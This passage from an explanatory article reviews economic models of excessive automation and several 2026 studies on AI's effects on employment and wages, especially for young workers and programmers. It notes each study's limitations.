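The result depends on how much laid-off workers spent in their own industry. If they spent 1 per cent of their income there instead of half, each replacement would cost the industry 70 cents, and firms would automate only slightly too much. A company selling software to businesses is closer to this case. The basic model also holds each firm's output fixed, so lower prices can't create jobs as they do in the software example. If laid-off workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

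Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that automation can also be wasteful because firms target jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. If a worker earns $40 an hour and could earn $25 in another job, a machine that does the work for $35 an hour saves the firm $5 an hour but costs the economy $10.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use ADP payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. ADP is the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They find no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

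The 19 per cent is the gap in employment between the more and less exposed groups, and it can be larger than the fall in jobs. For example, if both groups started at 100 and the less exposed group grew to 110, the more exposed group would be at about 89, a fall of 11 per cent. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and base pay has barely changed. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their work.

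Critics have suggested other causes, such as higher interest rates and remote work. The gap in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* remains after the researchers control for both, and after they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. The paper describes its findings as descriptive and doesn't claim that AI caused the gap.

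Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the US government's household survey. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes another one doesn't count as unemployed.

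*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Danish data on which firms use AI to compare employment at firms that first used it in 2023 with the path each firm was already on. By late 2025, these firms had fallen 11 per cent further behind their path than other firms had. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. Wages did not change, and the firms were too small to affect national employment. The comparison links the change to firms that use AI, but early adopters may have had other reasons to hire less.

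Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found nearly the opposite. Their study for the investment firm Apollo compares 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude. Real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the most exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The figures cover workers of all ages, so a fall in employment among the youngest might not show up.

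### Programmers

Demand for programmers seems to be recovering, but less so for beginners. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software listings had risen 15 per cent, led by senior and AI-related roles, while young developers' employment had fallen 20 per cent. This fits the idea that AI makes experienced reviewers more valuable. However, listings only count jobs offered, and employers may also have become more cautious about training beginners.

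The wider industry is still shrinking. According to Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026), the US information sector lost 23,000 jobs in August, compared with an average loss of 8,000 a month over a year. That sector also includes businesses such as film and telecoms, so the figure is weak evidence about programmers, and it doesn't show what caused the losses.

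None of these studies separates speed from cost. They measure whether AI could do a job's tasks, or whether people use it. The gap for young workers was visible in August 2025, before anyone could buy the strongest models at different speeds, so fast tiers can't have started it. Freelance work would allow a better test, because clients pay by the job and set deadlines. If freelancers who cut their prices kept the clients who could wait but lost urgent jobs to AI, speed would be a more likely cause than cost.
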